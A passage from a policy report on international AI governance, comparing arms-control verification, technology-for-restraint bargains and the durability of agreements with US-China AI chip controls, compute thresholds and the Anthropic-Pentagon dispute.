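The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 kept *m* small. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile, part of which looked like a banned one. The American inspectors could weigh large vehicles leaving the factory, and x-ray some of them, without going inside. They learned whether banned missiles were coming out but relatively little about how the permitted ones worked.

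Politics also helped, as Mikhail Gorbachev accepted far more inspection than earlier Soviet leaders had. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

The INF inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. Gate inspections at Votkinsk could not have ruled out production elsewhere, so the two countries always needed intelligence to look for undeclared activity.

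The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the convention's founders, had a veto. The Soviet Union then built an enormous secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials attributed the deaths to contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more about the programme after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

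Biological weapons are hard to inspect for because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats but could expose secrets from biological defence and industry. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, American officials thought that effective inspections would have to be more intrusive, but that even the proposed ones would reveal too much.

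Inspectors can count AI chips as they leave the factory, as they can missiles, because chips are valuable physical objects made in a few factories. The United States and China could begin with INF-style checks of this kind, which would expose few secrets. Limits on training would require them to look at the work inside data centres, as inspectors would have had to do in biological laboratories, because the same chips can train a medical model or a dangerous one. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

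## Sharing technology in exchange for restraint

Nuclear technology is dual-use, and the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) offered states help with nuclear energy if they promised not to build nuclear weapons. A leader in AI might secure restraint in a similar way, by sharing useful AI technology with states that agree not to develop its most dangerous forms.

### The nuclear bargain

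The first drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not offer technology in exchange for restraint. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states objected that this would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. Washington and Moscow had to take the objections seriously because American intelligence had listed several of the objectors among the countries that could build a nuclear weapon within a decade.

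Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear uses. In return, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also gives them technical help.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, treat the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for future technology races. They acknowledge that Dane Swango rejects this reading. Swango argues that in 1968 the United States had not committed itself to helping states that gave up weapons, and that it also shared nuclear technology with some countries outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the non-nuclear states would not have accepted the treaty without the promise of help, whatever the United States intended. After India's nuclear test in 1974,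 most major suppliers began to insist that recipients join non-proliferation agreements, which tied help more firmly to membership.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although about 40 could build them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason, since some countries that could have built a bomb rely on American protection.

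### A leader, a laggard and the gap between them

Stafford and Trager's preliminary draft paper contains a formal model of two states competing in AI, one of which leads by G discoveries. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν and causes an accident with probability φ. Every accident costs both states λ.

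Each new discovery at the frontier has a probability θ of being transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gains τ in every later period, and the loser loses κ. A discovery that only one state has is worth α to it per period, and this benefit continues after the race ends. Once both have it, each gets α/2, so the leader loses as much from a transfer as the laggard gains.

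Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant. The leader does not share the final breakthrough. If the leader withholds a transfer or the laggard does any research, both resume racing and never cooperate again.

The leader and the laggard can both gain from trading technology for restraint. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents. But each also has a reason to refuse, as one of the paper's examples shows. The example sets α at 0.9, ν at 0.4, θ at 0.1, the expected accident cost λφ at 0.25, τ at 1, κ at 4, and δ, the weight on the next period, at 0.95.

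If the laggard accepts the deal, it saves 1.25 per period (1 on research and 0.25 on its own accidents) but gives up its chance of winning. It prefers the deal when it is two or more discoveries behind, but refuses when it is only one behind because its chance of winning is then worth more than the savings.

For the leader, refusing a single transfer keeps 0.45 (half of 0.9) in every later period, which is now worth:

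0.45 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) ≈ 8.6

The race that follows would bring more accidents, which would reduce the leader's payoff by 0.25 per period until someone reached the breakthrough. The present value of that loss is about 2.7 if the leader has a 4 per cent chance of reaching the breakthrough in each period (0.4 × 0.1). The leader will therefore share only if avoiding the risk of losing the race is worth roughly another 6 to it. In this example, that risk is large enough at a gap of two but not at three or more, and the bargain works only when the gap is exactly two.

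*The IAEA Solution* finds more generally that, when the rewards of winning are high, agreement requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large. Lowering the stakes can make agreement harder. If κ falls from 4 to 1, the leader has so little to fear that it refuses to share, whatever the gap. If small advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stop racing even without an agreement, but if they are worth too much, no gap prevents a race.

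The bargain can sometimes work without full monitoring. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret but has no reason to cheat if the breakthrough is far off, or if accidents are likely or severe. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one discovery on a fixed timetable.

Sharing technology can also persuade a laggard to stop racing when cash fails. If the leader only pays the laggard to stop, the gap keeps growing until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to pay. The laggard expects this and keeps racing. Shared knowledge lets the laggard resume the race if the leader breaks the deal. Under other assumptions, however, only cash persuades the laggard to stop.

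The laggard has to concede a great deal. In the example, it accepts a loss of 4 in every period after the leader wins, and it has no further moves. A real government that expected a permanent loss might prefer sabotage or war, which are not options in the model.

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, turns the idea into a proposal for the United States and its democratic allies. The name recalls President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. Members would make three commitments:

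- regulate advanced AI at home to common safety standards
- share its benefits widely, especially with poorer members
- stop non-members from undermining the first two commitments, using export controls on chips and cloud computing

Recipients would help design the benefits and could choose among subsidised use of models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. Other members and experts from a central organisation would check whether each state applied the standards. A state that broke them could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models. American policy already includes the export controls but has no binding federal counterpart to the other two commitments.

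The plan, like the NPT, rests on four premises:

- The supplier can exclude others from what it offers.
- Access is worth more to the recipient than racing.
- Sharing does not itself bring the danger closer.
- The supplier can see misuse and withdraw access.

### Can the supplier shut others out?

The United States and its allies can mostly control the supply of chips, although smuggling weakens that control. O'Keefe estimates that they account for more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* claims that China's chips are at least a generation behind and that their production is severely constrained. American Compass is campaigning for a ban on all sales to China, but Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output are consistent with its claim.

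Models are much harder to withhold than compute, since Chinese developers release capable ones that anyone can download. The United States would have to offer access to clearly better models to secure much restraint in return.

Suppliers also have to keep to their own conditions. After 1974 the main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. In 2008 the United States wanted closer ties with India and persuaded the group to exempt it from those rules. India could then buy civilian nuclear technology while keeping its weapons and staying outside the NPT.

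AI suppliers face similar temptations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". The US government has since obtained investment and help against Iran in its dealings with Gulf states. A government that has already provided such favours in exchange for chips has less reason to accept safety conditions as well.

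### Is access worth more than racing?

Most countries cannot build a frontier AI system, so they give up little by promising not to. Under the model, the leader therefore has no reason to offer them much in return. Their cooperation could still matter, because a country with cheap electricity could host a developer that wanted to avoid stricter laws elsewhere. O'Keefe also worries that states will loosen their rules to attract AI companies.

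These countries would also need more than permission to use a model to benefit. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) calculated that moderate use of an advanced model through paid remote access cost about $18 a month, or 9 per cent of monthly economic output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Such prices have been falling quickly, but about a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) predicts that education, infrastructure and local businesses will matter as much as access, which makes a serious offer expensive.

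Some governments may nevertheless want useful services more than a national laboratory. A health ministry that wants faster diagnosis, for example, may not care where the model was trained. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, advises the United States to support practical AI applications abroad, partly to reduce demand for "sovereign frontier compute".

The recipient also has to believe that the supplier will deliver. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could go back on its promise, leaving a country that had relied on it more vulnerable than before. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offers little reassurance, because its draft text commits members only to "collaborate in good-faith" on distributing the benefits of AI. A government asked to give up large training runs would probably want to know how much computing capacity it would receive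 and when.

### Does sharing bring the danger closer?

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. It then used the reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion. The promise did not clearly rule out such explosions. India was not an NPT member, and the reactor was not under IAEA inspection, so nobody was there to check what happened to the plutonium.

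Matthew Fuhrmann's 2009 study covered more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme, particularly if they faced security threats. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow later found a link between weapons programmes and the IAEA's own technical help.

These findings may partly reflect which governments seek nuclear assistance. A government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to seek reactors and training, so some recipients might have started weapons programmes anyway. Fuhrmann also found that NPT members were less likely to start weapons programmes, although states with no interest in weapons would have found it easier to join the treaty.

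Other studies distinguish between kinds of help and stages of a weapons programme. Matthew Kroenig examined sensitive assistance, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material and plants for producing it, and found that recipients were more likely to acquire weapons. Nicholas Miller concluded in 2017 that researchers had overstated the link between nuclear energy and the spread of weapons. An energy programme gives a country more technical ability, but it also attracts attention that can expose secret weapons work and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, whom Stafford and Trager cite, found that the prospect of civilian help persuaded some states to join the NPT. This research suggests that suppliers should withhold the most sensitive technology and attach conditions to the rest.

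That advice is harder to follow with AI. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5 per cent of the uranium isotope used in bombs, while weapons typically contain about 90 per cent, so inspectors can watch for further enrichment. AI chips can switch from harmless to dangerous work without any comparable step. A supplier can limit how many chips it provides, but the number needed for a given capability falls as methods improve.

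Sharing could also create more competitors. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that spreading computing capacity to many states could make it harder to coordinate responsible use. Dennis and colleagues write that technology transfers may bring a laggard close enough to the leader to draw it into a race it would otherwise have avoided. The bargain in *The IAEA Solution* avoids this by keeping the gap between them constant, but real governments have no agreed unit for measuring that gap.

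### Can the supplier see misuse and stop it?

India's 1974 nuclear test was obvious, but by then Canada could no longer take back the CIRUS reactor it had supplied. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, which kept the reactor running until 2010.

A company that provides remote access can cut it off in minutes. It can also see how much capacity a customer uses, and a developer can monitor what people ask its model to do. For chips inside a recipient's own data centre, the supplier would need inspections or monitoring equipment of the kind Harack and colleagues propose.

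Easy withdrawal protects the supplier but makes the recipient less secure, a problem that the nuclear comparison tends to hide. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can trust the deal because it keeps what it receives and can race again if the leader cheats. A country with only remote access, however, would lose everything as soon as the supplier changed its mind. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use this dependence to extract unrelated concessions.

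### What to share

The options differ most in what remains with the recipient after a dispute.

| What is shared | How easily the supplier can withdraw it | How far it helps a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | It can stop deliveries but cannot recover installed chips | A lot, if the rival has enough of them to train models |
| Remote access to chips | Immediately | Considerably, though the provider can limit the amount and watch for large runs |
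| Use of a model on the developer's machines | Immediately | Less, though a rival can use its answers to help train another model |
| A downloadable model | It can't | A lot, since the rival can retrain it and remove its safeguards |
| Safety research | It can't | Usually less, though some methods also make models more useful |
| Revenue | It can stop future payments | As far as the money can buy chips and staff |

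GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* describes money as the most flexible option for recipients, but notes that it may not give them a role in developing AI. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy. For example, extra computing capacity for schools is a benefit, but it becomes a source of power if someone uses it to train a military model.

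Letting the recipient own some older chips and rent time on the newest ones could protect both sides. The recipient could continue essential services on its own chips if the supplier broke its promise, but would lose access to the newest ones if it misused the technology. The United States lets China buy the H200 but not the newer Blackwell chips, which resembles the model's rule of handing over older discoveries, except that the United States asks for no restraint in AI development in return.

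Safety research is a poor bargaining chip. If a rival's model could cause an accident that crosses borders, the side that is ahead has reason to share its safety methods without asking for anything in return, and withholding them as punishment would put its own people at risk.

### Oxford's framework

While O'Keefe starts from the power of suppliers, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) starts from the countries that current AI development may leave out. The framework, from Oxford University's AI governance programme, defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". It combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous abilities.

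The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) gives examples from an expert workshop of ways to widen access to AI. India could host a shared public service that offers open models, multilingual data and computing credits to other countries. Patent pools, which have widened access to medicines, could do the same for AI techniques. Countries could also form coalitions around shared needs, such as computing capacity or training.

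These ideas would probably promote development more than restraint. A country that has downloaded an open model keeps it even if it ignores every safety rule. Computing credits would give the provider more influence because it could stop issuing them. The framework aims both to transfer technology and to prevent dangerous abilities from spreading. These aims will therefore sometimes conflict, and someone will have to decide which models are safe to give away.

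*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes controlled flows of compute, algorithms and data to developing countries. It cites the technology-transfer provisions of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. These provisions are a weak precedent because they require rich countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the poorest countries, but do not oblige anyone to deliver a particular technology.

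### Near-equals and dependent states

Trading technology for restraint suits cases where the recipient country cannot easily replace what the supplier provides. For example, a government that hosts a cloud company might accept safety inspections to keep its supply of American chips. Such a trade is much less likely to work between the United States and China.

In the model, a laggard that is close behind refuses the deal because it might still win. China has far less computing power than the United States, but its models are close enough to the frontier for its leaders to think they can catch up. The two governments would also have to agree on who was behind, and China would have to accept that the United States would reach the most powerful systems first. China's foreign minister ruled out something similar in September 2026, saying that fairness meant neither side seeking "unilateral absolute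 advantage". O'Keefe concedes that Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened if China built its own independent chip industry and stayed outside the agreement.

Rivals can share narrower things. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States gives other governments, including China's, tracking data to prevent satellite collisions, which create debris that endangers everyone's satellites. Sharing more complex safety technology has a mixed record. *Keep your enemies safer* argues that scientists must cooperate closely to pass on practical know-how without revealing secrets. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began security exchanges in the 1990s, but these ended in 1999 amid American accusations of Chinese spying.

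The United States and China could instead act together as suppliers, as Washington and Moscow did in the 1960s. Both could require countries that wanted their chips, cloud services or most capable models to follow the same minimum safety rules. O'Keefe notes that a country that dislikes American conditions may now get a less demanding offer from China. Common rules would remove that option, though smaller countries would have good reason to resent restrictions that the two suppliers did not accept themselves.

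Agreements that trade technology for restraint would also not limit the race between the leading AI powers. The NPT committed the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament but set no limits on their arsenals. The combined American and Soviet stockpile grew from about 39,000 warheads in 1968 to more than 60,000 in 1986.

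## What makes an agreement last

The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. The deal had strict inspections and a procedure for restoring sanctions if Iran cheated, but neither could stop an American president from withdrawing.

An agreement is durable if it stays in force, which is different from being enforceable. Enforceability depends on what a party loses by breaking the agreement while it is in force. Parties can obey an agreement until one of them lawfully ends it.

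An agreement may not last if a new government rejects its predecessor's policy, a growing power refuses to keep accepting a smaller share, or new technology makes the terms meaningless. Sometimes one party simply wants different terms.

### The short life of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could import American AI chips with few limits, while China and other countries under an arms embargo could get almost none. Most other countries faced a national ceiling of 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A government in this middle group could double its ceiling by signing an arrangement with Washington on export controls and security, which gave many governments a reason to negotiate.

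That offer lasted less than four months. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and allied governments had protested against the rule. The replacement took 18 months, and until then the old text remained in the regulations. Companies could ignore the ceilings, but the rule had also written some older guidance into law, and they could not be sure whether those parts still applied.

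BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. The Diffusion Rule had been law for 22 months, but BIS wrote in the new rule that the old one "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA. BIS kept a few parts of the old rule, including the worldwide reach of its controls over chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

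The effort to keep chips from China continued after the change of government and became stricter in places. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) presents the new controls as a sequel to the old ones. But the promise to the middle group did not last, and a government that had planned a data centre around its ceiling for 2027 had no claim against anyone when the ceiling disappeared.

Policy can also change without an election. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule. WilmerHale read this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. If other officials prevail, the rule could change again under the same president.

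### Japan outgrows its share

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan accepted the smaller share partly because the United States could have outbuilt it. The three countries also agreed not to add fortifications to many of their Pacific islands, which left Japan dominant in its own waters.

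By the early 1930s Japan had a larger industrial base and had seized Manchuria, and the naval officers who considered the ratio a humiliation had become more powerful in Tokyo. The treaty had remained in force despite cheating on cruisers and aircraft carriers, but in December 1934 Japan lawfully ended it by giving the required two years' notice. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and within a year Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

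A compute limit based on today's shares would have the same weakness. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and Beijing would find a fixed ratio harder to accept as Huawei's output grew. Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that this could take many years, so the limit would still be useful for some time.

The shift in power can also come from a country outside the agreement. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, set equal limits for the United States and Russia and none for China. China has far fewer warheads than either country but is arming rapidly, according to *Russia Says It Won't Breach Limits of Expired Nuclear Treaty* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. When New START expired in February 2026, the White House told NPR that President Trump wanted to bring China into arms control talks. A third country approaching the frontier could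 similarly strain an AI limit between Washington and Beijing.

### How a compute threshold decays

A legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is meant to separate the most capable models from the rest. As developers find better training methods, they can reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a model that once took C₀ will take, after t years:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

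With a threefold improvement each year, a run that needed 10²⁵ FLOP needs 10²⁵ / 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, two years later. A developer could then train an equally capable model at about a ninth of the threshold.

The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues analysed models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The 95 per cent confidence interval was five to 14 months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that the improvement was about fourfold a year.

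| Estimate | Improvement per year | Compute needed after two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slowest | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 × 10²³ |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Amodei | 4 times | 6.3 × 10²³ | 9.8 × 10²¹ |
| Ho and colleagues, fastest | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²¹ |

The slowest and fastest estimates differ by a factor of about eight after two years and more than 200 after five, so nobody drafting an agreement today can know what its threshold will mean in five years.

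Later research has widened the disagreement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and other colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores across many tests and found somewhat faster progress than earlier work had. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models without particular innovations to see how much each one had contributed. They found that much of the improvement appears fully only in large training runs. If they are right, someone with a small hidden cluster has gained less from better methods than the averages imply, and a low threshold would become outdated more slowly than a high one.

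The November rule's limit of 12 million TPP weakens over time in the same way. A customer just below it can perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. If methods improve threefold each year, then after two years that customer could use the same amount of compute to achieve what takes about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, well above Europe's threshold.

Thresholds can also become too broad. As chips get cheaper, more developers train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and these models are no longer exceptional. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level by mid-2025. A regulator with a fixed threshold therefore spends more of its time on ordinary models, while some dangerous ones may fall below it.

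### The Pentagon asks Anthropic for new terms

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using a special version of Anthropic's Claude model in March 2025. That version's terms of use always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

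That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance when they wrote the existing laws.

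On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and its contractors. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

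Two courts have since reached different results. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) objects that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty the armed forces face when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

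On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Anthropic under another law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the California court applied a law that requires a bad motive and found none, while the Washington majority held that its law requires only a reasonable fear that the product could fail the department. The dissenting judge thought that both laws require malice. The ruling covers the department's own systems and its contractors' work for it, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

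On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) expects the court to grant the request, because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

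Even the California court accepted that the department could choose another supplier. The limits on Claude's military use could therefore last only as long as the department wanted to keep buying it, and the department demanded their removal within months of signing. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. If the September ruling stands, developers also risk being excluded from military work when they build safety restrictions into a model, which gives them a reason to offer weaker restrictions.

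### Foreign users lose access overnight

A government can also change the terms between a company and its customers. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that it would disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown.

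Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*, the company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and concluded that it exposed only minor, already known flaws. Outsiders could not check that conclusion against the government's letter, which gave no details. American agencies and Britain's AISI had tested the model for weeks before its release, but British users still lost access to it.

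Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. A foreign hospital or ministry could have kept every term of its contract and still lost the service that evening. The rescission of the Diffusion Rule, which removed an export category for model weights in November, offers foreign customers little reassurance, because the government was not enforcing that rule when it cut off access to two models in June.

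### Planned endings and temporary exits

Parties that expect conditions to change can decide in advance how the agreement will change. Barbara Koremenos analyses this choice in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). In her model, states cannot know beforehand how an agreement will divide its benefits. They learn from experience, although unrelated events also affect the results and make them hard to interpret. States can sign for a limited period and then renegotiate, which protects each side against being stuck with a bad bargain. However, renegotiation takes time and resources.

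A limited term makes most sense when the division of benefits is very uncertain and renegotiation is easy. If the results are hard to interpret, the first term should be longer, because the parties need more time to learn. Koremenos's main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany and Italy did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever under a treaty whose effects they could not foresee, so the negotiators settled on a 25-year term, followed by a conference on whether to extend it. The expiry date helped produce a lasting treaty, which the members made permanent in 1995.

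An escape clause gives more limited relief by letting a party suspend a duty for a time without leaving the agreement. The 1930 London Naval Treaty, which extended the Washington limits to smaller warships, allowed a member to build more if a country outside the treaty threatened its security. That member had to notify the others, who could then increase their own fleets in proportion. An AI agreement could similarly let members exceed a training limit after a non-member had done so. The conditions have to be strict, or a party could use the clause whenever compliance became inconvenient.

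The Washington Naval Treaty had most of the flexibility that Koremenos recommends. It ran until the end of 1936 and would have continued if no member had given notice to leave. It required a conference after eight years to consider new technology, and another within a year of any such notice. Members could suspend most of their duties during a war that threatened their security at sea.

These clauses made the treaty's end orderly. The other powers had two years to prepare, and in 1936 the United States, Britain and France agreed to keep a limit on the size of each battleship. They raised that limit in 1938 when Japan would not disclose its plans. But no clause could keep Japan in the treaty. By 1934 Japan knew exactly how the treaty divided the benefits and wanted equality, which the United States and Britain refused. Renegotiation helps parties who have learned something new about their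 bargain, but only if there are still terms they would all accept.

New START was more rigid. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. The treaty ran for ten years from February 2011 and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries used in 2021. It had no provision for suspending its terms, but Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, accusing the United States of violations, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026), a history by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

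In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump declined and called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", as NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026) reported. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later Russia's foreign minister promised that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

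*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In November, Russia and its allies still expressed regret that nobody had taken up Putin's idea (Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026).

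A better default might have helped New START, whose terms let a president end the limits by doing nothing. If the treaty had continued until someone gave notice, as the Washington treaty would have, Trump would have had to withdraw openly. He might have done so, since he had already left the Iran deal and the INF Treaty, but some leaders who would let an agreement lapse would hesitate to withdraw from it. An AI agreement could combine this default with a review every two years. The parties would then have to discuss outdated terms, but the agreement would continue if they failed to agree on new ones.

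### Keeping the terms up to date

An agreement with a compute threshold needs a way to change it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In California, a state department must recommend changes to the legal definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

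The Montreal Protocol shows that states can do something similar. A two-thirds vote of its members, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The new limits then bind every member without further ratification. Voting cannot settle a dispute between two countries, so the United States and China would need a different rule. They could agree that a threshold will fall by, say, half each year unless both decide otherwise. Because estimates of progress differ so much, technical staff would also have to check each year whether the schedule still matched what models could do.

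Permanent staff can preserve cooperation when leaders lose interest. American and Russian officials exchanged more than 25,000 notifications during New START's 15 years, or four to five a day, according to NPR. After Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, it continued to send notices of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. More recently, CAISI's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived the change of administration.

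### Laws and costly investments

Legislation is usually harder to undo than an order or regulation because the House, the Senate and normally the president have to agree to repeal it. In December 2023, Congress passed a law that bars a president from withdrawing from NATO without an act of Congress or the support of two-thirds of the Senate, although no court has tested it. In the Anthropic dispute, a law against mass surveillance with AI would have bound the department whichever company it bought from.

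A president can still decline to enforce a law. In 2024 Congress voted to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The ban took effect in January 2025, and Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing it while he sought a buyer. Legislation protects an agreement best when someone other than the president, such as a court or an injured company, can demand that the government carry it out.

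The parties can also make investments that would be hard to abandon. The United States and Russia kept operating the International Space Station together after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Russian section provided much of the propulsion that kept the station in orbit, and the American section supplied most of the power, so neither side could easily run it alone.

Money already spent offers much weaker protection. The Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia to Germany cost about €10 billion, but Germany stopped its approval process in February 2022, before the pipeline had carried any commercial gas. An investment makes an agreement last only if both parties still expect to gain from it and leaving would hurt them both. If the United Arab Emirates has already put its promised money into American data centres by the time G42's exemption comes up for renewal in April 2027,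 it will have less to bargain with.

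## How rivalry between states changes the incentive to comply

The penalties and shared investments that hold an agreement together may not deter a state that expects AI to put it permanently ahead of its rival. Some people conclude that safety agreements between the United States and China are bound to fail. Their argument has four premises:

- Whoever wins the race will gain lasting power.
- Safety measures slow a developer down.
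- Rivals cannot see how careful the other side is being.
- Companies act in the interest of their own state.

If all four are true, each government gains by cutting corners, expects its rival to do so unseen, and has companies that will help.

### How strong the premises are

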